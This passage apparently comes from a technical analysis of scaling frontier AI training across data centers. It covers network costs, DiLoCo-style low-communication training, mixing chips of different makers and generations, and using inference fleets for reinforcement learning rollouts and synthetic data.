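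| Part of the design | Figure |
|---|---|
| Model | 72 trillion parameters, of which 4 trillion work on each token |
| Data | 2,000 trillion tokens, in batches of 1.1 billion |
| Training compute | 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP in 100 days, at 30% of peak 8-bit speed |
| Time to compute one update | 4.8 seconds |
| Link between neighboring sites | 6,000 Tbit/s each way |
| Time to exchange gradients | about 0.22 seconds, of which 0.024 is travel time |
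| Cost of fiber and its installation | $290 million |
| Cost of switches | $120 million |

If none of the exchange between data centers overlapped with computation, the run would take about five days longer than on a single campus. The network would cost $410 million, less than 1% of the $90 billion for the buildings. The racks would cost another $150 billion.

The cost estimate leaves out the long-distance transceivers. The 23 links would need about 350,000 of them, each carrying 800 gigabits a second. At an assumed $5,000 apiece, they would cost $1.8 billion and make the network five times as expensive, but the network would still cost less than 1% as much as the buildings and racks. The bandwidth of each link is ambitious, at 30 times the capacity of MAREA, a large transatlantic cable. But Meta's *Building Prometheus* (2026) describes a network with 16,000 to 48,000 Tbit/s between each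 pair of its data center regions.

The assumed batch size is more doubtful. Epoch AI extrapolates it from a published law in which the critical batch size grows roughly with the square root of the amount of training data. If the critical batch size instead levels off at 17 million tokens, as it did for the OLMo models, the run would need 118 million updates. Each would take 0.07 seconds to compute and 0.22 seconds to exchange, so the run would last about 400 days.

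The design also assumes new, purpose-built sites with identical racks, and that engineers have already solved the problem of coordinating the chips inside each site. Its smallest site has 44,000 Tbit/s of network ports, more than three times what its two links need. An existing inference site with 100,000 H100s and one 400-gigabit network card for every eight chips has a total of 5,000 Tbit/s, less than a single link in the design needs. A smaller model would need less bandwidth, but the site would also need those cards for its internal traffic.

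Digging the 4,800 km of new trench would also be slow, since the route crosses many states and needs permits in each. Epoch AI expects companies to prefer large single campuses while they can get the power, and to split runs between regions at around 10 GW. A project using existing chips can't wait for new trenches or large campuses, so it would depend on fiber that is already in the ground.

### Training with fewer exchanges

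The alternative to a faster link is to use it less often. Researchers at Google DeepMind introduced the best-known method, *DiLoCo* (short for distributed low-communication training), in 2023. It has two loops:

1. Every site starts a round with the same parameters.
2. Each site trains on its own data for *H* updates, called *inner steps*, without contacting the others.
3. Each site subtracts its final parameters from the ones it started with. The difference shows how far, and in which direction, its training has moved the model.
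4. The sites average these differences. The average is called the *outer gradient*.
5. In the *outer step*, a second optimizer treats the outer gradient like an ordinary gradient and updates the shared parameters. The next round starts from the result.

If the outer optimizer only subtracted the outer gradient, the new model would be the average of the sites' models. DiLoCo adds momentum, which carries over part of the movement from earlier rounds and produces a much better model than averaging does.

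Synchronizing once per round cuts the traffic between sites by a factor of roughly *H*, the number of inner steps. In the trillion-parameter example with 100 inner steps, the sites exchange 32 terabits every four minutes instead of every 2.4 seconds. That averages 133 gigabits a second, a third of the speed of one H100's network card. But plain DiLoCo sends everything at the end of the round, so the sites either wait for the transfer or pay for a fast link that is idle most of the time.

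*Streaming DiLoCo* (2025) removes that burst. It divides the model into fragments and synchronizes them at different times, so a small part of the model is always in transit. The sites keep training while a fragment is being sent and merge it when it arrives a few steps later. Streaming DiLoCo also sends each number in 4 bits, which would reduce the traffic in the example to a steady 33 gigabits a second.

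In both versions the sites still have to keep pace with one another. Decoupled DiLoCo removes that requirement (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, April 2026). Each group of chips (a "learner") trains without waiting for the others. A central program on ordinary processors collects fragments of the model from whichever learners have sent them, gives more weight to learners that have processed more data, and sends back the merged result. In the tests, the model was split into 24 fragments, and one was sent at every step.

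| Method | Largest model tested | Reduction in data sent between sites | Reported cost in quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiLoCo (2023) | 0.4 billion parameters | up to 500-fold | small |
| Streaming DiLoCo (2025) | 4 billion | about 100-fold, without bursts | little or none |
| DiLoCo scaling laws (2025) | 10 billion | depends on *H* | eight sites instead of one: like having 1.5 times less compute |
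| Decoupled DiLoCo (2026) | 9 billion | about 100-fold | no clear loss on benchmarks |

The last two rows seem to conflict. In the scaling-law study, which Epoch AI summarizes, the penalty rose with the number of sites. If that trend continues, matching the result from one site would take about 1.2 times as much compute with three sites and 1.8 times as much with 23. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) also treats poorer merging as a drawback of communicating less. Yet Douillard and colleagues found almost no difference between ordinary training and training with eight learners. After a trillion tokens, their 5-billion-parameter model averaged 69.8 on text benchmarks and 58.8 on image benchmarks, compared with 70.1 and 58.7 for ordinary training. This may be because the newer merging method is better, or because benchmark averages are too noisy to detect a small rise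 in loss. Douillard and colleagues also report that the method compares better with ordinary training as models grow, which would help a large run.

But these experiments are small. The run on a trillion tokens took about 3 × 10²² FLOP, and the three-campus example would take more than 300,000 times as much. A project that otherwise couldn't use two of its three sites could tolerate a 20% penalty, but nobody outside the large labs knows what the penalty would be at that scale.

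One experiment by Douillard and colleagues comes close to consolidation. They used a method called Decoupled DiLoCo to train a 2-billion-parameter model on four learners, and added distant learners whenever capacity was free. Half of the run's total computation took place while the extra learners were present. Doubling the learners during those periods cut the training time by 25%, and quadrupling them cut it by 38%. With ordinary data parallelism, doubling made the run 2% slower, because new sites first had to receive a copy of the model and then slowed every exchange. The gains for Decoupled DiLoCo exactly match what perfect sharing of the work would give, so the times were probably modeled rather than measured. Still, the quality of the model held up, and a project could add each data center as soon as its owner released it.

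Reddy (2026), in *A Link Budget for Learning*, simulated four sites sending DiLoCo updates over 1,000 km to test how good the fiber link has to be. On a very small model trained to completion, sending 5 bits per number raised the loss by only 0.4% and let each wavelength carry three times as many updates as sending 16 bits. Losing the link for 2% of the rounds also did little harm. A language model with 70 million parameters tolerated a single bit per number early in training, but the very small model did badly with precision that low by the end of its training.

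Reddy also found that two kinds of error can ruin a run. Each block of numbers shares a scale factor, and an error rate of one in a million in those factors was enough to make the language model diverge. Compression errors can also build up. With 4-bit updates, the small model's loss was 1.8% worse after 40 rounds but 86% worse after 640, because the central copy and the sites' copies had drifted apart. A short test of a new link could easily miss this kind of fault. The drift disappeared when the center updated its own copy with the same rounded update it sent out.

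### What companies have done so far

Google has trained leading models across several sites since its first Gemini. According to Glenn K. Lockwood, the head of Google Cloud said the company trained that model "across multiple sites, and multiple clusters within those sites", with synchronous updates between them. Google's sites tend to be close together. In 2024 it had three around Omaha about 15 miles apart and a fourth some 50 miles away, according to Patel and colleagues. Epoch AI thinks the buildings that trained Gemini 2.5 were also near each other. OpenAI has confirmed that it trained GPT-4.5 on more than one cluster.

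Meta provides the best example of linking data centers already in use. Within months, it linked 129,000 H100s in five production data centers on one campus, Techstrong.it reports. Its Prometheus site in Ohio was running ordinary web traffic two years ago. *Inside Prometheus* (Lee, Bayani and colleagues, 2026) says the site now has hundreds of thousands of GPUs in several connected buildings, and that its first phase trained Meta's Muse models. This doesn't establish that all of those GPUs worked on one run. Both cases involve a single owner and a few miles of fiber, so they are evidence for linking buildings on a campus, not data centers in distant cities.

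The public test of synchronous training over the longest distance took place in May 2025, when Nvidia trained a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centers 1,000 km apart. It used a method similar to the one in Epoch AI's design. The test shows that the method works over that distance, but the three-campus run is much harder because it involves a third site and gradients 26 times larger.

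Other claims describe capacity or plans rather than finished models:

- Microsoft says the network between its AI data centers carries up to 400 Tbit/s and lets customers train across several regions. It finished the first data center at its Fairwater campus in Wisconsin by June 2026 (WisBusiness' *Microsoft brings online ‘world’s most powerful supercomputer’ in Mount Pleasant* (2026)), and has another Fairwater site in Atlanta. Fast links between them would make a joint run possible, but they are not evidence of one.
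- Meta plans to extend its clusters to regions hundreds of kilometers apart, according to Fierce Network's *To Meta, data centers are the new consumer electronics*. It also expects Prometheus to reach about a million GPUs working in lockstep.
- WhiteFiber, a smaller cloud company, has linked two data centers over 83 km of previously unlit fiber. WEKA's *Scaling AI Across Sites* (2026), an advertisement by one of its partners, gives a bandwidth of 136 Tbit/s and a round trip of 0.9 milliseconds. That would be enough for the trillion-parameter example, since two sites could exchange gradients in about 0.12 seconds.

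Low-communication methods have had their largest public trials on the open internet. INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model from the startup Prime Intellect, trained on a trillion tokens using DiLoCo with 100 inner steps per round and 8-bit updates. In each round, its sites computed for about 38 minutes, then exchanged updates for 7 minutes. Epoch AI estimates that the result was about as capable as a conventionally trained model that used similar compute. By December 2025, the largest internet-based pretraining runs had used up to 6 × 10²³ FLOP, roughly a thousandth of the largest conventional ones. Covenant AI was then training a 72-billion-parameter model on a network about 300 times slower than a frontier data center's. Epoch AI thinks these projects lack chips more than bandwidth. A government or a large cloud company would have plenty of chips and much faster links.

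SpaceX reportedly had trouble connecting Colossus 1 to campuses more than 10 miles away, and others linking existing sites could have similar problems. Light crosses 10 miles of fiber in less than a tenth of a millisecond, so distance alone can hardly explain the delays, unless SpaceX was splitting single copies of the model between campuses. The cluster's aging network and mixed chips seem more likely causes.

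## Training on chips of different generations and makers

Most large pools of existing chips include different generations or makers. A run across Colossus 2, Abilene and New Carlisle would combine Nvidia's Blackwells with Amazon's Trainium chips. Even an all-Nvidia pool would include millions of Hoppers alongside the faster Blackwells.

Standard data-parallel training waits for the slowest copy of the model at every update, so fast chips can spend much of their time idle. Suppose a run has 100,000 H100s and 100,000 Blackwells, and each Blackwell is 2.5 times as fast as an H100. Together, the two groups could train 3.5 times as fast as the H100s alone. But if each group gets half the batch, the Blackwells finish in 40% of the time the H100s take and then sit idle. The run is then only twice as fast as on the H100s alone, which is 57% of what the chips could do together. The Blackwells alone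 would have been 2.5 times as fast, so adding the H100s made the run 20% slower.

### Dividing the work by speed

Engineers can fix this by dividing the batch in proportion to each group's speed. Of a 16-million-token batch, the Blackwells would take 11.4 million tokens and the H100s 4.6 million, so both would finish together. The software then has to weight each copy's gradient by the number of tokens used to compute it, or the H100s' data would count for too much.

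They can also divide the layers into groups called *stages*, which work like an assembly line, or *pipeline*. With 120 layers, the Blackwells would take 86 and the H100s 34, which uses over 99% of their combined capacity. Longer pipelines lose more to rounding. With ten stages of each kind, the ideal is 8.6 layers per Blackwell stage and 3.4 per H100 stage, and the closest workable split, 9 and 3, wastes about 5% of the capacity.

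In *H2*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a 100-billion-parameter model on 1,408 chips of two kinds. Dividing the model's layers equally among the chips made each update take 26% longer than fitting the division to each kind of chip.

Work has to be divided according to measured speed, because rated speed can be misleading. One chip in the same study had at least 1.5 times the rated speed of Nvidia's older A100 but processed only 99.5 tokens a second. Another, rated below the A100, processed 143.7. The first chip had only 32 GB of memory, so it lost time moving data to and from its server's main memory.

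There are a huge number of ways to divide the work, but software can find a good one quickly enough. *HetAuto* (Qi, Su and colleagues, 2026) counts more than 10¹¹⁰ ways to train an 80-layer model on three clusters with 1,024 chips in all. Its program took two and a half hours to plan a run on 736 chips. Tang and colleagues' program, which considers fewer options, planned one on 1,408 chips in 12 seconds.

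### What makes chips hard to mix

Chips support different number formats. An A100 has no 8-bit floating-point mode, so it has to use 16 bits even if the H100s beside it use 8. An H100 is 3.2 times as fast as an A100 when both use 16 bits and 6.3 times as fast when only the H100 uses 8, so the best division of work between them depends on the format. Chips also add numbers in different orders and round as they go, so the same matrix multiplication can give slightly different results on each.

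Memory limits often rule out the ideal split of a model's layers between different chips. Meng, Sun and Zhu (2026), in *MemX*, trained a 32-layer model on two kinds of chip, with 32 GB and 64 GB of memory. Based on the chips' speeds, the 32 GB chips should have held 21 layers, but they ran out of memory. In the split that worked, the 32 GB chips held only 8 layers and were idle 59% of the time. Meng and colleagues report that the mixture delivered 35% of its joint capacity, but their timings imply about 70%. They seem to have divided an average per chip by a total for two chips.

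A chip that is short of memory can discard intermediate results and recompute them later, which requires up to a third more arithmetic. Putting the chips with the most memory at the start of the pipeline also helps, because more pieces of the batch are in progress there at once. H100s and Blackwells are easy to pair because a Blackwell has about 2.4 times the memory and 2.5 times the speed of an H100. Nvidia's H20 is harder to pair with either, because it has 96 GB of memory but only 15% of an H100's speed.

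Chips from different makers can't directly take part in the same all-reduce. Nvidia's communication library, NCCL, works only with Nvidia's chips, and AMD and Huawei have their own equivalents. A general library such as Gloo can connect them by copying data through the servers' ordinary processors, but this is slow. *HetCCL* (Wang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) instead sends data directly between different makers' chips through network cards, which follow a common standard. It uses a hierarchical all-reduce in which each maker's chips use their own library for the first step. This gave 17 to 19 times Gloo's bandwidth, but made each training step only 17% faster for a model with 8 billion parameters, because most of the step was computation.

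The software for each chip is a bigger obstacle. A *kernel* is a small program that performs one operation on a chip, such as multiplying two matrices. Engineers write kernels for Nvidia's chips in CUDA. Google, Amazon and Huawei each have their own system for preparing programs for their chips (XLA, Neuron and CANN), and none of these can run a hand-written CUDA kernel. PyTorch, the most widely used training framework, hides many of the differences for standard operations but not for a lab's own kernels. Even fairly similar chips need different code. Nvidia's GPUs run threads in groups of 32 and AMD's data-center GPUs in groups of 64, so a kernel written for groups of 32 may run slowly on AMD's.

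Finally, small numerical differences can build up. If two copies of a model apply the same update with different rounding, their parameters drift apart unless the software regularly resynchronizes them. In a mixture-of-experts model, a tiny difference can also send a token to a different expert.

Tang and colleagues trained a 20-billion-parameter model for 300 updates on each of four kinds of chip. The loss differed from an A100's by 0.4 to 1.2% on average. A lasting 1% difference would matter in a large run, but this measure also includes random variation in both directions. *Every Activation Boosted* (2025), a report on the Ling 2.0 models, is more reassuring. It compares training on Nvidia's Hoppers with training on other chips and finds an average difference in loss of no more than 0.1%, with no steady drift. Qi and colleagues leave open how mixed arithmetic affects training.

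### Keeping each maker's chips in a separate group

Some of these problems disappear if each maker's chips train a complete copy of the model and exchange only occasional updates, as in DiLoCo.

| Obstacle | What happens to it with separate groups |
|---|---|
| Number formats | Mostly disappears, since each group can use its own formats and convert its updates to a shared one |
| Memory per chip | Eases, but each group needs enough memory for a complete copy |
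| Communication libraries | Disappears, since updates can travel between ordinary servers |
| Compilers and kernels | Remains, since every maker's chips need a program for the whole model |
| Numerical differences | Eases, but a group with a consistent error still affects the shared model |

Groups still work at different speeds, and letting each go at its own pace can harm the model. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* includes a test on eight groups of Google chips, four using TPU v5p and four using another type (given as v5e in the text but v6e in a table). The slowest group was 18% behind the fastest before the researchers added further random delays.

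When the system waited for all eight groups, the chips did useful work 84% of the time. When it waited for only one, that rose to 100%, but the 2-billion-parameter model's average score fell from 54.4 to 51.4 on text and from 37.6 to 25.7 on images. Giving slower groups a short grace period raised the scores to 55.3 and 37.0 and still kept every chip busy.

### Mixed runs so far

Early systems mostly mixed generations of Nvidia chips. Whale, for example, combined V100s and P100s in 2022. The experiments of 2025 and 2026 include more makers and much larger clusters:

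| Experiment | Chips | Model size (parameters) | Throughput |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | 8 Nvidia H200s and 8 AMD MI325Xs | 7 and 8 billion | 94 to 98% of an all-Nvidia server, per chip |
| Tang and colleagues | 768 chips of three kinds | 100 billion | 90 or 109% of the three kinds working separately |
| Tang and colleagues | 1,024 chips of four kinds | 100 billion | 77 or 104% of the four kinds working separately |
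| Qi and colleagues | 32 H20s, 64 H800s, 128 A100s and 512 Huawei Ascends | about 20 billion | 1.57 times that of a uniform division on the same chips |
| Li and colleagues | up to 10,112 chips in nine clusters | 100 billion | about 94% of training in a single cluster |

*Joint Training on AMD and NVIDIA GPUs* (Hu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) reports the cleanest test. The test gave the AMD chips fewer layers and used only one maker's chips within each pipeline stage, so the two makers' chips communicated only between stages, where communication is simplest. The AMD server was slightly slower by itself, so the mixed run lost at most about 2% of the servers' combined capacity. But the test used only two servers and ran for 500 updates, and training often froze during development.

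In the experiments by Tang and colleagues, the lower figures are for mixed runs that kept the batch size each kind of chip used alone, so each chip had less work. The higher figures are for runs with a batch enlarged to match the number of chips. Results can exceed 100% because a chip with little memory wastes time when it trains alone, and in a mixed pipeline other chips can handle the memory-heavy stages.

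The 1.57-fold gain in the fourth experiment is weak evidence of how much mixing chips slows training, because Qi and colleagues did not test a uniform cluster. Their baseline also required every pipeline stage to have the same number of chips, so the 32 H20s limited every stage to 32 chips. In the experiment, Nvidia and Huawei chips did train one model together, over links of about 10 gigabits a second between clusters.

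Tests that mix GPUs of different speeds give similar results. *HARP* (2025) got 82.7% of a uniform cluster's throughput from a mixed cluster with 93% of its peak speed, a loss of about 11% from mixing. *Zorse* (2025) found that each type of GPU was about as efficient in a mixed cluster as in a uniform one. *HexiSeq* (2026) came within about 0.5% of uniform clusters with similar total speed, but only in simulation. *ETH* (2026) applies mixed pipelines to three versions of Huawei's Ascend 910B, and to A100s combined with gaming GPUs.

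*Di-PS* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest mixed run with published details. The run trained a 100-billion-parameter model on 2.3 trillion tokens over 33 days, using chips from unnamed makers. The fastest chips had about 2.3 times the rated speed of the slowest. Each cluster trained its own copy of the model and exchanged parameters about every two hours with 16 ordinary servers, over links of 10 to 25 gigabits a second. Exchanging and updating the parameters took about 6% of the training time. The model beat Meta's Llama 3.1-70B on all seven benchmarks reported.

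Simpler methods might have failed. In a smaller test, letting clusters send updates whenever they were ready stopped a 1-billion-parameter model from converging, even when the clusters' speeds differed by only 10%. Li and colleagues fixed this by having the central servers compare each update with earlier ones and limit the effect of any that were unusual.

The run used many chips but relatively little compute. Its 10,112 chips had a combined rated 16-bit speed equal to about 3,300 H100s. Training took about 1.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or 1/250 of what 100,000 H100s could do in 100 days. The largest published test of a mixed run in which the chips share a single pipeline is by Tang and colleagues, on 2,432 chips.

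Epoch AI considers mixed hardware a solvable engineering problem, and these results support that view for GPUs and similar chips. No published pretraining run seems to combine Nvidia's chips with TPUs or Trainium, the mixture an American project would most need.

### How long porting takes

A lab that already trains on several makers' chips could start quickly. Anthropic, for example, uses Nvidia GPUs, TPUs and Trainium. A lab whose training code runs on only one maker's chips would first have to *port* it, or adapt it to run on the others. Nobody seems to have published how long this takes for a frontier model.

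Meta's experience with AMD gives a rough idea of how long it takes to port training to another maker's chips. Meta began using AMD chips for inference in 2024, and AMD launched the MI350X in mid-2025. *Architecting for Hardware Diversity* (Zhang, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) reports that by October 2026 Meta was training recommendation models on tens of thousands of MI350Xs. The port therefore took at most about 16 months from the chip's launch, with help from AMD's engineers.

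Tuning made training up to 1.5 times as fast as the first direct port, so a project that skipped it could lose a third of its speed. After tuning, AMD's MI350X reached 101% of the throughput of Nvidia's B200, a Blackwell chip. The comparison favors AMD because Meta runs its MI350Xs at 1,000 watts but limits its B200s to 750 instead of the usual 1,000. Recommendation models are also harder to port than language models in some ways, since they use a greater variety of kernels and matrix sizes.

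AI coding tools have made porting easier. At Meta, AI agents compile the translated code and use the error messages to fix it until it builds. They also write replacements for missing libraries. Agents that tune kernels have made them 1.6 to 2 times as fast. Zhang and colleagues say this has fundamentally lowered the cost of switching from Nvidia, but they don't give porting times with and without the tools. The work suits AI agents because they can compare a new kernel's output with the original's and time both.

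Testing is harder to shorten because some faults build up slowly, as the compression errors did in Reddy's simulations. A reasonable guess for late 2026 is that getting a large model to train correctly on a new maker's chips would take a few weeks, and making the training fast and reliable would take another month or two.

Smaller ports involved much the same work. The *JuZhou 1.0 Technical Report* (2026) describes moving an image generator's training to 224 accelerators from the Chinese maker Hygon. The move required patching individual operations, checking gradients from end to end and dealing with slow communication between servers.

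A project can also avoid mixing chips by switching from one maker's chips to another's between stages of training. The training software still has to be ported, but the two makers' chips never have to run in sync. A Huawei-led group says it post-trained DeepSeek's V4-Pro, a 1.6-trillion-parameter model, on at least 1,000 Ascend 910C chips (Tom's Hardware's *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*).

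### Which chips to leave out

A project should leave out any group of chips that adds less speed than the rest of the run loses by including it. If the run already has speed *R*, the new group has speed *r*, and the mixture delivers a fraction *e* of the joint capacity, the group is worth including only if

**e × (R + r) > R, or equivalently r/(R + r) > 1 − e**

If mixing chips reduces the joint speed by 6%, as it did for Li and colleagues, a new group has to supply more than 6% of that speed to make the run faster. In a run with a million Blackwells, or 2.5 million H100e, adding 100,000 A100s would supply only about 1.2% of the joint speed at 16-bit precision, so the project should leave them out. A million H100s would supply 29%, so the project should include them. Once a run consists of separate groups, adding another may slow it by much less than 6%, so a smaller group can be worth including.

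Preparation time also reduces a group's *r*. If porting takes 60 days of a 100-day run, the group can contribute for only 40 days, so its *r* should be 40% of its actual speed.

A group that can't hold a complete copy of the model can't train separately, though its chips might still fit into another group's pipeline. Very slow groups are also useless, because their updates are out of date by the time they arrive. In early tests by Li and colleagues, the system discarded many updates when groups' speeds differed by more than a hundredfold. But a group of slow chips can keep up if it has enough of them. For example, 250,000 H100s are about as fast as 100,000 Blackwells. The chips left out can still do other work, such as generating rollouts. An H20's large memory is more useful for that than for pretraining.

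## Using inference chips for reinforcement learning and synthetic data

Chips that can't join a pretraining run can still help train the same model. Reinforcement learning needs huge numbers of attempts at tasks, and generating an attempt takes much the same computation as answering a user. The attempts are independent, so groups of chips working on different ones don't have to exchange data. Each group only needs to receive new model weights and send back finished attempts. The weak networks of inference halls therefore matter much less than in pretraining.

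Generating the attempts also takes most of the training time. It took over 70% in tests reported in *ROSE* (Gao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), and *TensorHub* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites cases above 90%.

### How an asynchronous system works

In the simplest setup, the same chips generate a batch of attempts, stop to train on it, and start again. *Asynchronous* reinforcement learning uses separate chips for the two jobs, so that neither has to wait for the other. Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues (2025), in *INTELLECT-3*, describe such a system at the startup Prime Intellect:

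1. Rollout workers, which are ordinary inference servers, each hold a copy of the model. For each update they make 16 attempts at each of 256 tasks.
2. Graders score the attempts. For mathematics, they compare the final answer with the known one. For coding, they run the program on up to 15 tests.
3. A coordinating program subtracts the average score for the task from each attempt's score. A positive result means that training should make the attempt more likely.
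4. The trainer, a tightly connected cluster, computes gradients from the attempts and updates the model.
5. The trainer broadcasts the new weights. The workers pause to load them, then continue their unfinished attempts.

Loading new weights in the middle of an attempt more than halved the time per update, to about 25 minutes. But it also means that several versions of the model may have written one attempt, all of them older than the version in training. The trainer corrects for this by weighting each token by

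**probability under the current model ÷ probability when the worker wrote it**

The INTELLECT-3 trainer ignores tokens for which this ratio is below 0.5 or above 5. The system also discards any attempt generated by more than eight versions of the model.

The ratio can differ from 1 even when the versions match, because trainers and workers use different software and round differently. Senghaas and colleagues warn that this can crash a run several days in. Mixing chip types would probably make the problem worse. In a mixture-of-experts model, the workers can record which experts handled each token so that the trainer uses the same ones despite rounding differences. This reduces the mismatch about tenfold, according to Prime Intellect's *RL at 1T Scale*. However, the record can reach hundreds of gigabytes, whereas the text of 4,096 long attempts takes up about one gigabyte.

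### Results from 2025 and 2026

*INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) describes Prime Intellect's earlier model, which used rollouts from volunteers' GPUs around the world. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) studies how results improve with compute, using a method called ScaleRL. In *AuroraRL*, Ruan, Luo and colleagues (2026) connected GPUs in up to four regions over ordinary links. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) covers the largest model with published details, a coding model from the software company Cursor.

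| System | Parameters | Chips | Lag in updates | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-2 | 32 billion | 4.5 times as much compute for rollouts as for training | 2 or more | 76.6 to 78.8 on a mathematics test |
| ScaleRL | 8 billion | 16 for training, 64 for rollouts in most tests | up to 8 | Pass rate close to the predicted curve |
| INTELLECT-3 | 106 billion | 128 for training, 352 for rollouts | up to 8 | 88.0 on a mathematics test, against 82.0 for another model with the same base |
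| AuroraRL | 4 to 14 billion | Mixed GPUs in up to four regions | 1 | Within 9% of the speed of one fast cluster |
| Composer 2 | 1.04 trillion | Three GPU regions, number unpublished | Minutes | 36.0 to 61.3 on Cursor's coding benchmark, including extra pretraining |

The INTELLECT-2 gain was small, perhaps because its base model had already had extensive reinforcement learning.

These systems used about 3 to 4.5 times as many chips, or as much compute, for rollouts as for training. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 870,000 H100e for inference at the end of 2025. At the same ratios, that fleet could supply rollouts to a training cluster of roughly 190,000 to 320,000 H100e, which is far larger than any published run.

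How much lag a run tolerates depends on the method. Jaghouar and colleagues found that training on attempts up to four updates old did not harm a 1.5-billion-parameter model, and Khatri and colleagues got their best results with a limit of eight updates. But when Senghaas and colleagues tried a different training rule with a lag of eight, the model's scores collapsed.

### Sharing chips with users

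Unlike a synchronous pretraining run, rollouts can use inference chips intermittently, when user demand is low. Gao and colleagues replayed a day of real user requests on eight GPUs and found that the chips used only 18.9% of their computing capacity on average. Operators need enough chips for peak demand, and in another trace, traffic in the busiest second of a five-minute window was over four times the average.

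One system keeps the users' model and the training model on the same GPUs and gives users priority. Switching a whole GPU back to serving users would take tens of seconds, which is too slow for a sudden burst of requests. With 16 to 64 serving GPUs, sharing made training 1.3 to 3.3 times as fast while still meeting the response-time targets. A lab that already rations its service probably has much less spare capacity than this test suggests.

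Cursor's supplier also reused production inference capacity for Composer 2's rollouts, according to Fireworks AI's *Cursor Composer 2*. Even interruptible chips are useful. In *RLBoost* (2025), each rented GPU server fetches the latest weights when it joins and starts work without waiting for the others, and the training cluster can carry on if the cloud company takes a server back.

### Sending a trillion-parameter model to other sites

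A full copy of the trillion-parameter model is two terabytes, or 16 terabits. Each site needs to download only one copy, because its workers can pass the weights to one another. Ye and colleagues found that avoiding repeated transfers between data centers cut the time GPUs spent waiting by a factor of up to 19.

Most parameters also don't need to be sent. Reinforcement learning typically uses steps about a hundredth the size of those in pretraining, and most of the changes are too small to alter a 16-bit number. Ruan and colleagues found that each update changed only 1 to 3% of the numbers in models of up to 72 billion parameters. For an 8-billion-parameter model, sending only the changes cut traffic 79-fold without losing any information. *SparseRL-Sync* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) estimates a cut of about 100-fold, and *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient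 Distributed RL* (2026) reports a similar one over the public internet. A 79-fold cut would shrink the two terabytes to about 25 gigabytes.

| Link to the site | Full copy | Changes only |
|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit a second | 4.4 hours | 3.4 minutes |
| 10 gigabits a second | 27 minutes | 20 seconds |
| 100 gigabits a second | 2.7 minutes | 2 seconds |

With an update every 25 minutes, a 10-gigabit link would be almost fast enough to send full copies, and a 1-gigabit link would easily be fast enough to send only the changes. In pretraining, a model of this size exchanged gradients every 2.4 seconds, and even 10,000 gigabits a second was too slow. The estimate for changes may be cautious, since Composer 2's updates compressed to "a handful of gigabytes", which its rollout clusters in the United States and Europe downloaded from ordinary cloud storage.

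### Which chips are suitable

A model writes one token at a time, and for each token the chips have to load the parameters it uses from memory. One load can serve many attempts, but each attempt also needs memory for its *cache*, the stored results from its earlier text. Writing therefore depends mostly on memory size and bandwidth. Reading a long file or a tool's output depends more on arithmetic speed, because the model can process many tokens at once.

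| Chip | Memory | Memory bandwidth (H100 = 1) | Peak arithmetic (H100 = 1) | Chips to hold a trillion parameters at 8 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 80 GB | 0.6 | 0.32 | 13 |
| Nvidia H20 | 96 GB | 1.2 | 0.15 | 11 |
| Nvidia H100 | 80 GB | 1 | 1 | 13 |
| Nvidia H200 | 141 GB | 1.4 | 1 | 8 |
| Nvidia Blackwell | about 190 GB | 2.4 | 2.5 | 6 |
| Google TPU v6e | 32 GB | 0.5 | 0.9 | 32 |

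The last column leaves no room for the cache, so real groups have to be larger. An H20 can generate long mathematical arguments about as fast as an H100. It is a worse choice for tasks that use tools, since 77 to 86% of the tokens in Gao and colleagues' tests were input.

A server with eight H100s can't hold a trillion-parameter model at 8 bits, so each copy needs at least two servers and a good link between them. At 4 bits, the model would fit in one server with 140 GB to spare. Composer 2 used a 4-bit format for rollouts, but its engineers had to modify the standard format because the unmodified version made training diverge. Prime Intellect gets the best throughput by spreading a model's experts over 32 or more GPUs, which exchange data at every layer. The halls with the worst connections can't do this well, so they would produce fewer attempts per chip.

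### Synthetic data and distillation

Inference chips can also generate training data in advance. This work has no deadline and needs no weight updates, so a project could start it on the first day, while engineers were still rewiring data halls for the main run.

Inference chips could generate far more tokens than the training run needs. Generating a token takes about two operations per active parameter, so an H100 sustaining 5% of its 8-bit peak would generate about 500 tokens a second with a model that has 100 billion active parameters. In 100 days, a million H100s would generate about 4,300 trillion tokens, or 24 times the 180 trillion needed for the run in the earlier example. The project could discard most of them, so the hard part would be choosing which to keep.

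INTELLECT-3's developers used small models for some of this filtering. A 4-billion-parameter model tried most problems 8 or 16 times to measure their difficulty, and a 7-billion-parameter model rechecked mathematics answers that the automatic grader had marked wrong. Volunteers' hardware can also generate the data, as it did for the four million worked solutions produced by Prime Intellect's SYNTHETIC-2 project.

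*Distillation* trains a model on the outputs of another, usually larger, one. Before its reinforcement learning, INTELLECT-3 was trained on a collection of about 220 billion tokens, mainly from sources that include solutions by DeepSeek-R1, a model about six times its size. Any inference fleet can generate and store such solutions. In *on-policy* distillation, the smaller model writes the attempts and the larger one corrects them. This requires the current version of the smaller model and tolerates little lag, as *Train High, Ship Low* (2026) points out, so distant chips are less suited to it. Distillation is a good way to make a cheaper model, but it is less useful for building a model better than any existing one.

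### What limits the useful number of rollouts

A large fleet could quickly run out of suitable tasks. If the model always solves a task or always fails it, every attempt gets the same score and the model learns nothing from them. Jaghouar and colleagues found that a 7-billion-parameter model barely improved until they removed the tasks that were too easy or too hard. INTELLECT-3 had about 73,000 tasks outside software engineering and used 352 GPUs for rollouts. At the same speed per GPU, a million of these GPUs would attempt every one of those tasks about 160 times in each 25-minute update. Large labs have more tasks, but they don't publish how many.

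Grading can also need a lot of ordinary computers. Each Composer 2 attempt ran in its own virtual machine with a full development environment, and Cursor's system manages hundreds of thousands of these per cluster.

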